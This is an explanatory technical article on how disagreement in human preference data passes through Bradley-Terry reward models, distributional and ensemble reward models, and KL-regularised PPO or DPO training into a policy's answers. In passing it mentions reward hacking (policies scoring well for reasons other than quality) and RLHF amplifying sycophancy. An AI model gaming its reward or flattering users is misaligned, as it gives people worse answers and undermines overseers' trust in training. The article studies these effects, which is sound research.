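# Do calibrated reward models pass their uncertainty on to policies trained with PPO or DPO?

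## Disagreement in preference data and the training steps it passes through

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgements. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many thousands of these comparisons to train the model towards the answers people choose. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 for InstructGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT, and developers have trained most chat assistants since then with some version of it.

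The people who make the comparisons often disagree, but the trained model may show very little of that disagreement. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a public that prefers apples to oranges by 70% to 30% and a model that comes out at 90% to 10%. A model sharpens a preference when it favours the majority's answer by more than the majority's share. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the minority's answer all but disappears. This is odd because RLHF usually uses an intermediate reward model to predict people's choices, and that model can be quite accurate about the 70/30 split.

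Suppose 100 people compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and 70 of them prefer A. The preference share of A, written p, is then 0.7.

### From votes to a reward

The classic method has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers written by people. They then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, called the score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained this way, with about 13,000 prompts for the first stage, 33,000 for the second and 31,000 for the third. For the reward model, labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs.

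To get from votes to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores and choices relate:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin, so scores of 0.85 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 5.85 and 5. Solving the formula for the margin gives log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference share p. For p = 0.7 that is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With only two answers, some margin fits any split short of unanimity. The assumption becomes restrictive with three or more, because one score per answer cannot represent a group that on balance prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

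The reward model learns its scores by minimising this loss:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r) ) ]

θ stands for the reward model's parameters, y_c for the response a person chose, y_r for the one that person rejected, and E for the average over all comparisons in the dataset. In the example, with margin m, the 100 votes contribute an average loss of −0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m). The slope of that expression is σ(m) − 0.7. Below a margin of 0.85 the 70 votes for A push the margin up, above it the 30 votes for B pull it down, and training settles where the predicted share is 0.7. So the loss does not in itself erase the minority signal, the information about what fewer people prefer, at least as long as all 100 votes go in.

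A reward model is calibrated if its predicted preference shares match the observed ones. In the best-known check, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) grouped test pairs by margin, the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, and counted how often people had picked the higher-scored one. With a calibrated model, people should pick that response 70% of the time when the margin is near 0.85. A reward model trained only on comparisons about helpfulness came very close to the ideal curve. One trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that people agreed with it a bit more often than its margins implied. Calibration was worse among high-scoring responses, which Bai and colleagues attributed to a shortage of data there.

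This is a check on groups of pairs, so it does not show how much people disagree about any single pair. A group with a 70% win rate could consist entirely of pairs that split people 70/30, or it could mix pairs that nearly everyone judges alike with pairs that split people evenly. In Anthropic's set-up, the person chatting with the model picked one of two replies and carried on, so a typical pair has one vote, which is not enough to distinguish these cases.

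### From the reward to the policy

The language model in training is the policy: for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The last stage looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The first term is the average score of responses y drawn from the policy. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as it was before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to raise its score. Developers include the penalty mainly because a policy that moves too far tends to produce responses that score well for reasons other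 than quality.

The 70/30 split enters this objective only as a reward difference of 0.85, so the best policy need not give A 70% of the time. How often it gives A depends on β and on the reference model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey, makes the general point that optimisation can narrow a policy's behaviour even where the reward supports a broader range of responses. Bai and colleagues fitted a model to predict votes, then used its score itself as the reward to maximise. They remarked that there was no good reason to use the score itself beyond precedent and simplicity.

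Calibration does help in one way, because it lets developers predict from a policy's reward how often people will prefer that policy to another model, provided its scores stay within the range that the calibration test covered. This guarantee is about win rates. Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer answer A and 30 prefer answer B. A policy that always answers A will be preferred to one that always answers B 70% of the time, as the reward model predicts, but it will never give the other 30 people the answer they wanted.

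Most discussion of this last stage concerns two algorithms. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), which both OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2022, the current policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring responses more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. PPO doesn't use the original votes directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption but replaces each score with a quantity computed from the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. In the example, a DPO policy is therefore trained on conflicting labels, with 70 comparisons pushing it towards A and 30 towards B, whereas the split reaches a PPO policy through the reward model's score.

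Training recipes have become longer since 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two examples. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, uses about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1 mixes such tasks with preference-trained reward models in its last stage. Preference training is now one of several parts of training, but it is still the part where people's disagreements enter.

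### How often annotators disagree

Later work has confused the disagreement figures from the two founding papers. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points, while a separate group who had contributed no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. The disagreement rates were therefore about 27% and 23%. Bai and colleagues instead measured agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, which was about 63%, giving the much-cited disagreement rate of 37%. They called this agreement poor and suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons behind it were an unlucky sample, since the reward model's accuracy was also several points lower on them than on the full test set.

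Xiao and colleagues attribute the 37% to Ouyang's team, as disagreement among annotators, and the 23% to Bai's team, as disagreement between annotators and researchers. In the original papers the figures are reversed, so the 37% comes from Bai's team and measures disagreement between annotators and researchers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) assigns the 37% to the right dataset but describes it as disagreement across raters. Researchers and crowdworkers have different instructions and purposes, so disagreement between the two groups is not an estimate of disagreement among crowdworkers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI study, provides a useful comparison.

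| Source | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% | about 27% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out labelers with each other | 77.3% | about 23% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | about 37% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other (training data) | 72% | 28% |
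| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | about 65% to 80%, by difficulty | about 20% to 35% |

These percentages are agreement rates, not preference shares. If every comparison split people 70/30, as in the running example, two people picked at random would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. The running example is therefore more contested than the average InstructGPT comparison. An agreement rate of 72.6% could mean that every comparison splits people about 84/16, or that people are unanimous on about 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. These two cases call for very different reward models, but we can't tell them apart from the average agreement rate.

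Datasets with several votes on each pair show disagreement better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes in two of them, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent, they found annotators on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists four public datasets from which one can compute a preference share for each pair. Such datasets are still the exception, and most comparisons for InstructGPT, for example, had a single labeler to save money.

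### Where a 70/30 split can come from

A record of 70 votes to 30 has at least three possible explanations, and they can all be true at once.

The simplest reason for disagreement is that people want different things. If response A is short and response B is long, for example, people who like long answers may choose B. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and differences over formatting in 20% and 32%. In 20% and 22%, the prompt was vague enough for the two responses to answer different, equally reasonable readings, which could divide even people with identical tastes. Overall, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved at least one cause of this kind. These figures rest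 on the researchers' own interpretation of why other people voted as they did, in fairly small samples, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately well.

Annotator mistakes can also produce a 70-to-30 split. Suppose all 100 people would prefer A on a careful reading because B contains a factual error, but 30 of them miss the error and vote for B. Zhang and colleagues found errors in the responses behind 14% of the MultiPref disputes and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Annotators are also inconsistent with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. That rate may not apply to preference votes, but it gives a sense of how large the effect could be. If two votes by the same person on the same pair differed 25% of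 the time, purely through random slips, the chance of a slip on any one vote would be about 15%, and a true split of 78 to 22 would appear in the data as 70 to 30.

The remaining possibility is that the reward model lacks data, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. This uncertainty is small with 100 votes on one pair but large with ten, since an evenly divided population gives A seven or more votes in about one in six samples of that size. Datasets usually have only one vote per pair, and then the reward model can learn a 70 to 30 split even when people agree about every pair. Suppose it has too few training examples to tell 100 different pairs apart. Everybody would prefer the first answer on 70 of them and the second on the other 30. One vote on each pair gives 70 to 30, and a margin of 0.85 minimizes the loss. The lack of data can also become a bigger problem during reinforcement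 learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that draws a similar three-way division, points out that the trained policy may produce responses unlike any the reward model was trained on.

The reward model outputs 0.85 in all these cases. Telling them apart takes more information than the vote count: second votes by the same people to expose slips, more votes per pair to reduce sampling error, and the voters' identities to show whether the dissent is systematic. Without it, a method has to assume a reason for the disagreement. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, assumes that each comparison has a true preference, estimates how likely each annotator is to report it correctly, and gives less weight to inconsistent votes. On that assumption, the 30 votes for B can only be errors. Assuming that dissent reflects a real difference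 in preference also calls for caution. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels that defends the dissenting annotator, acknowledges that a 2–1 split may just mean one person misread the post.

It is still unclear how much of the disagreement in practice is error. Slocum and colleagues, citing other work, write that much of the variation in Anthropic's data is thought to be random noise. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggests that disagreement there is more a matter of taste. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other reached about 95% agreement, so some of the original disagreement must have been oversight, though they may also have deferred to one another. Anthropic's dataset has mostly one vote per pair, so the votes alone are not enough to determine how much of its disagreement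 is error.

### What it could mean to pass uncertainty on

Suppose the 70/30 split is real and the reward model has it right. There are still several things one might want from the policy.

One way a policy can reflect a 70/30 split in preferences between responses A and B is to produce them in the same proportions, answering A about 70 times and B about 30 times when given the prompt 100 times. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching, which means that the relative probabilities of the policy's responses equal the preference shares that the reward model implies.

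A policy can also be calibrated in the sense that it states its confidence correctly. It could answer A every time and still, when asked how people would vote, put A's support at about 70%. On questions of fact, a model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Slocum and colleagues test this separately, on factual multiple-choice questions. Factual calibration is easy to confuse with preference matching, where 70% is the share of people who prefer an answer rather than the chance that it is correct.

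Another aim may be caution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that agents normally treat a learned reward as ground truth once training on it begins, and proposes shrinking the reward wherever annotators disagree. In the example, this would weaken the push towards A without aiming for 70/30. The policy would stay closer to the reference model's existing split, which might be 50/50 or 95/5.

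A policy can achieve any one of these without the others. Whether calibrated reward models pass their uncertainty on is mainly a question about the first, the match between response frequencies and preference shares, because PPO and DPO directly change response probabilities. Whether such a match is desirable depends partly on which of the causes above produced the 30 votes for B.

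## What a reward model can record about disagreement

The fitted margin between A and B records how the votes split, but nothing about why. Consider two imaginary populations. In the lukewarm population everyone leans mildly to A. Each person's own margin, meaning how much more that person values A than B on the reward scale, is 0.81, so anyone would pick A about 69% of the time. In the divided population 70% of people favour A with a margin of 4, and 30% favour B with a margin of 4. Someone with a margin of 4 picks the favourite 98.2% of the time, so A's share of the vote is

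0.7 × 0.982 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.693

The log-odds of 0.693 are 0.81, so the reward model ends up with the same margin in both populations and is calibrated in both.

The fitted margin isn't the average of people's own margins either. In the divided population that average is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6, and a reward margin of 1.6 would predict a share of 83%. The two numbers differ because votes hardly register how strong a strong preference is: a person with a margin of 4 already votes for the favourite nearly every time. Suppose the 30% favoured B with a margin of 10 instead of 4. The average margin would fall to −0.2, in B's favour, while A's share would slip only from 69.3% to 68.7% and the fitted margin from 0.81 to 0.79. (Such averages assume that one person's 10 and another's 4 lie on a common scale, which votes cannot confirm.)

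All this assumes that the reward model is trained on every vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers commonly collapse several votes on a pair into one majority label. A 70/30 split and a 99/1 split then both become "A wins", and the data for that pair no longer limit the reward margin between its two responses.

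### What the votes leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous either-or votes on a pair determine only the overall lean, not the persistent disagreement (how far people's own leanings differ) or the fraction of people who have no preference but must choose anyway. An even split can come from people whose preference changes from one occasion to the next, from two equal camps that never waver, or from a population with no preference at all. With a 70/30 split, as many as 60 people in 100 may have no preference. If 40 want A and the other 60 choose at random, A gets 70 votes on average.

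Asking the same person twice separates some of these cases. In both the lukewarm and the divided populations, votes by two different people would conflict about 43% of the time. Two votes by the same person would conflict equally often in the lukewarm population, but only 3.5% of the time in the divided one. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the different-person rate minus the same-person rate gives the persistent disagreement, if a person's two votes are independent given that person's leaning. This condition may fail, because someone who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference.

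The tests use only simulated votes, built from the proofs. For each pair, a rule had to decide whether to respond to disagreement by averaging out noise, personalising or asking a further question. With 512 anonymous votes per pair and nothing else, the rule did little better than chance. It became reliable only when it also had repeat votes and abstentions.

Even repeat votes from each person may not reveal a population's average preference. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of votes per person, two populations can produce the same voting patterns and have opposite average preferences. The difficulty again comes from strong preferences. A person who picks B 99.9% of the time has a margin of about 7, and one who picks it 99.999% of the time has a margin of about 11.5, but a handful of votes from each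 will look identical.

Votes also depend on how much attention voters pay. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a vote as the reward difference multiplied by the voter's attention, plus a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. In this model, any assumed rewards fit the observed vote shares exactly under some set of defaults, so a larger reward model or more votes of the same kind won't recover the rewards. One proposal is to record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a decision model in which choices alone can be used to estimate only the product of how strongly people prefer an answer and how much evidence they want before deciding. Response times make it possible to separate the two.

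### Pooled votes and the Borda count

With three or more responses, a single score for each may not even reproduce the vote shares. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which they define as anything that influences the votes but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is voting or which instructions that person received. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model that pools such votes ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. This is the share of votes a response wins against each alternative, averaged over all alternatives.

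Training minimizes the loss when each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. At that point, a response with a higher score always has a higher average win rate. The predictions can still be wrong for particular pairs of responses, as long as the errors cancel out in each response's average.

If we add two poor answers, C and D, to the running example, the reward model can score B above A even though 70 of the 100 people prefer A. Suppose those 70 rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the other 30 rank them B, C, D, A. Answer A wins 70% of the votes against every rival, so its average is 0.70. Answer B wins only 30% against A, but everybody prefers it to C and D, so its average is 0.77 and it gets the higher score. Solving for the scores gives a predicted share of about 43% for A against B, when the real share is 70%.

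The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. Real preference data don't fit these assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, repeats the warning that Borda counting can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as A does here. It also cites the objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a practically endless set of possible responses, many of them similar, and changes while people are still voting. The Borda result is best read as a description of what pooling tends to do, since no actual reward model will match it exactly.

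Averaging over opponents also discards how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that asks customers of its college-admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from wealthier families and slightly prefer other content, so the reward model gives the information a low score, even though the few who need it would benefit greatly. They prove that even unlimited comparisons of this kind do not in general determine which response has the higher average value to people, so no method can reliably correct the error from comparisons alone.

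If the variation that hidden context adds is independent and has the same distribution for every response, the reward model does rank responses by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues also concede that giving more weight to intense preferences is risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence.

### Reward models that output a spread

A distributional reward model outputs a range of possible scores for a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues try two forms. Their mean-variance model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and treats the score a random person would give as a draw from the normal distribution with those values. The predicted share is

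P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the part of the logistic function. A share of 70% requires the fraction in brackets to equal 0.52. Training adjusts the means and the standard deviations together to make the observed votes as probable as possible.

Their categorical model assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of evenly spaced score levels. To predict a vote, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which A's level is higher than B's, counting ties as half. Unlike a normal curve, this form can have peaks at both ends, so it can represent a response that people either love or hate. However, both forms draw the scores of A and B independently, so neither can represent that the people who love A are the ones who hate B.

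The models were tested on Anthropic's preference data, in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without information about which standard applied to each comparison. In this test, r² is the fraction of the variation in scores explained by differences between responses, and the rest is attributed to hidden context. For the mean-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had their lowest r² on the mixture, so both detected its conflicting standards without labels for them.

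The spread was also informative about individual responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the categorical model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 32.1% of cases when it compared average scores. When it compared the lowest percentile of each response's spread, the rate fell to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The rate for an ordinary reward model trained on the same mixture was 25.1%, so the categorical model did better only when it used the spread. These results come from ranking existing answers and don't show the effect of penalising variance while training a policy.

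A third kind of distributional reward model is an ensemble, a set of reward models that may score the same response differently. What the differences mean depends on how the ensemble was made. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) train three models on the same dataset with different random starting points and data order, and treat a large gap between their scores as epistemic uncertainty. Given enough data on a response, such models might agree completely about it even if people don't. Each of the two models of Siththaranjan and colleagues, by contrast, should keep its spread however much data it gets, because the spread represents differences among people.

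### Why comparisons do not fix the variance

Vote shares can't fully determine the means and standard deviations in the mean-variance formula, because each share fixes only the ratio of the difference in means to the combined spread. If A and B both have a standard deviation of 1, means 0.74 apart give a share of 70%, but so do means 7.4 apart if both standard deviations are 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* states more generally that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all predicted shares unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every mean.

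This ambiguity is limited, because rescaling everything changes neither which of two responses has the larger spread nor r², which is a ratio. If scores were normal and independent, one could work out the relative spreads from many comparisons among the same few responses. But a response often appears in only one comparison, and a single vote share can't determine two means and two standard deviations. A 70% share fits equally well whether people are divided about A and indifferent to B or the reverse. In the anchor study's trials, the means and standard deviations of an ordinary mean-variance model were strongly correlated, and the model predicted preferences about as well as a Bradley-Terry model.

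The proposed remedy is to add some absolute judgements to the relative ones. Each response in an extra dataset gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its quality reaches a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. If the fractions of people who would say yes are q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + s · z₁

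In this example, the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people think a response reaches the low threshold and 50% think it reaches the high one, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If 98% think it reaches the low threshold and 50% the high one, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 1. With two thresholds, people's judgments of a single response are therefore enough to show how divisive it is.

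The results below are for reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. The anchor labels come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another language model. RewardBench is a benchmark with one designated better response per pair, and PPE-P is a benchmark of human preference votes. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

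| Training data | Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref | Mean-variance | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| MultiPref | Mean-variance with anchors | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |
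| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean-variance | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean-variance with anchors | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Anchors clearly help on RewardBench. They improve predictions of human votes only slightly for HelpSteer3, and the plain Bradley-Terry model still predicts them better for MultiPref. Majority labels worsen these predictions on both datasets. None of the models predicts human votes well, and half of the Brier scores on PPE-P are worse than the score from always guessing 50%.

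It is also doubtful that the anchored model's variance measures disagreement among people. The proof requires the fraction of people who would accept a response at each threshold. The experiments instead derived each response's anchor labels from its score under an existing reward model or an AI judge, and a single score doesn't show how people's opinions divide. The resulting spread could reflect how unpredictable the judge's scores are across similar responses, and neither benchmark compares it with actual disagreement among people. Anchors did recover the true spread in a simulation, but the study drew those labels from the same distribution the model was being trained to learn.

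Ratings also provide absolute information. Lou and colleagues train a mean-variance model on ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, so the rating scale fixes the units. Their most accurate version scored 92.9% on RewardBench, against 92.0% for the same design without a variance. But the most accurate version's training loss is the squared difference between the rating and a score drawn at random from the predicted distribution. On average this loss equals the predicted variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean, so training pushes the variance towards zero however much the ratings differ. A version fitted to the ratings by maximum likelihood, which rewards an accurate variance, scored 91.7%. A higher benchmark score is thus poor evidence that a model has learned how much people disagree.

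### Pairwise calibration of an ensemble

Halpern and colleagues put the disagreement into a set of reward functions, each of which represents one consistent point of view. Reward function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble's predicted share is the total weight of the functions that score A above B:

p̂(A over B) = Σ_j α_j · 1[ r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B) ]

The bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this predicted share matches the real share for every pair of responses. In the running example, seven of ten equally weighted functions would rank A higher. An ensemble is approximately calibrated if the squared gap between the two shares, averaged over prompts and pairs, is below some small number ε.

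A fairly small ensemble is enough in principle. If each of k reward functions reproduces the preferences of one randomly chosen person, the ensemble's expected squared error is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions that is at most 0.01, a typical error of about ten percentage points. But nobody observes people's complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable even for one prompt with all vote shares known. Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, training the first on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error, and readjusts the weights after every addition.

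They tested it with Llama-3-8B on four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, whose "votes" come from ten reward models instead of people. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than the best possible single reward function, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The measured errors include sampling noise. If people split 70/30 on a pair, even a perfect ensemble would have a squared error of about 0.05 when measured against a sample of four votes.

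The "best possible single reward function" is an easier benchmark to beat than it seems, because Halpern and colleagues use only which response it scores higher, not by how much. If 70% of people prefer response A, the benchmark still predicts 100% for A, a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. A calibrated Bradley-Terry model predicts 70% and has no error on that pair. The experiment shows that a small ensemble represents vote shares better than any single ranking can, but not that it predicts them better than an ordinary calibrated reward model. Halpern and colleagues compare against a ranking because they have in mind a separate policy trained on each reward function, and under a weak KL penalty such a policy mostly follows the ranking.

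An ensemble can match every vote share without showing which people agree with each other across prompts. Suppose a second prompt also splits people 70/30. The 30% who dissent might be the same people both times, or the two groups of dissenters might not overlap at all, and an ensemble built on either assumption would be perfectly pairwise calibrated. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any ensemble that fits the shares, without claiming to reconstruct the real groups.

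Pairwise shares also leave out information when people rank three answers to one prompt. If half the population ranks them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and nobody puts B first. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair still splits evenly, but a third of people put B first. Calibration on pairs ensures that the model predicts these shares correctly, but it doesn't establish how strongly the dissenters feel or whether they form a group. A training algorithm that receives only the reward margin must treat the lukewarm population and the divided one the same, because the margin is 0.81 for both.

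## The policy that reward maximisation with a KL penalty asks for

How much of the 70/30 split survives in the policy's answers depends on what the training objective does with the margin of 0.85.

We can isolate the objective by assuming that the reward model and the optimisation are both perfect. Any gap between the policy and the 70/30 split then comes from the objective itself. A perfect reward model predicts the right share for every pair of responses, not only on average across groups of pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* calls such a model correctly specified. Perfect optimisation finds the policy with the highest possible value of the objective.

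### Expected reward without a penalty

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so we can set B's score to 0 and A's to 0.85. If the policy answers A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected reward is 0.85q, which is highest when q is 1. A policy that always answers A therefore has an expected reward of 0.85, compared with 0.59 for one that matches the votes.

The size of the majority makes no difference. Xiao and colleagues take a 51/49 split, for which the margin is just 0.04, and prove that the best policy still gives the majority's answer every time. They call the result almost trivial, since a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the highest value. The best policy can mix answers only when the vote is exactly tied. Using the vote share as the reward, instead of its log-odds, wouldn't change this. If 70% of people prefer A, a policy that always answers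 A gives a randomly chosen person their preferred answer 70% of the time, while one that matches the 70/30 split does so only 58% of the time.

The same problem arises with a distributional reward model. If μ(y) is the mean of its scores for response y, the policy's expected reward is Σ π(y) μ(y), which doesn't include the spread. A response that half the population scores at 4 and the other half at −4 therefore counts as much as one that everybody scores at 0. The spread has no effect on which policy is best unless developers build it into the reward, for example by subtracting some of it from the mean. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because it depends only on the policy's and the reference model's probabilities.

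### The best policy with a penalty

The penalty does keep some of B in the policy, because it makes further increases in A less and less worthwhile. For one prompt, the full objective is

Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise this total, so a small increase in probability must be worth the same for every response. The value of a small increase is the derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β. Setting it equal to one constant for all responses and solving for π(y) gives

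π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response y by e^(r(y)/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Xiao and colleagues reach the same formula by rewriting the objective as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only if π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this kind of reinforcement learning is a form of distribution matching, in which every gradient step on the objective moves the policy towards π*. DPO has the same optimum under its own assumptions.

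Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z. Taking logarithms and putting in the Bradley-Terry margin gives

log( π*(A) / π*(B) ) = log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + (1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) )

The policy's log-odds of A over B are the reference model's log-odds plus 1/β times the preference log-odds, however many other responses there are. For p = 0.7, this gives the following frequencies of A when the policy answers either A or B.

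| Reference model, A/B | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/99 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 98.0% |
| 20/80 | 27.6% | 36.8% | 57.6% | 99.92% |
| 50/50 | 60.4% | 70.0% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
| 70/30 | 78.1% | 84.5% | 92.7% | 99.99% |

In the bottom row, the reference model already favours A 70/30 before preference training, perhaps because it was trained on text by people who split the same way. At β = 1, preference training multiplies these 7-to-3 odds by another 7 to 3. This counts the same preference twice and raises A to about 84%.

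The meaning of β varies between papers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for example, multiplies the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so a larger β in that paper means a weaker penalty.

The identity also makes the best policy depend on the scale of a mean-variance reward model, which the votes do not determine. With an even reference model and β = 1, means 0.74 apart lead the best policy to answer A 68% of the time. Means 7.4 apart fit the same 70% share if the standard deviations are ten times as large, but they lead the best policy to answer A 99.9% of the time. The reward model with more predicted disagreement therefore produces the more one-sided policy, because the policy depends on the gap between the means and not on the standard deviations.

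### Whole groups of responses

People who worry about minority views usually care more about a kind of answer, which a model can word in many ways, than about one exact text. When the responses that give that kind of answer have different scores, their average score is not enough to predict how often the best policy will give it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that the best policy shows a behaviour more often than the reference model exactly when e^(r/β) has a higher average over the reference model's responses with that behaviour than over those without it.

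Suppose half of the reference model's responses take view A and all score 0.85. The other half take view B, with half of those scoring 2 and half scoring −2. View A's average score is higher by 0.85, but at β = 1 the average of e^r is 2.34 for view A and 3.76 for view B. The best policy therefore takes view B 62% of the time, mostly with responses that score 2. A weaker penalty shifts even more probability to the highest-scoring responses. Under a strong penalty, e^(r/β) is nearly linear in r, so view A becomes more likely because its average score is higher.

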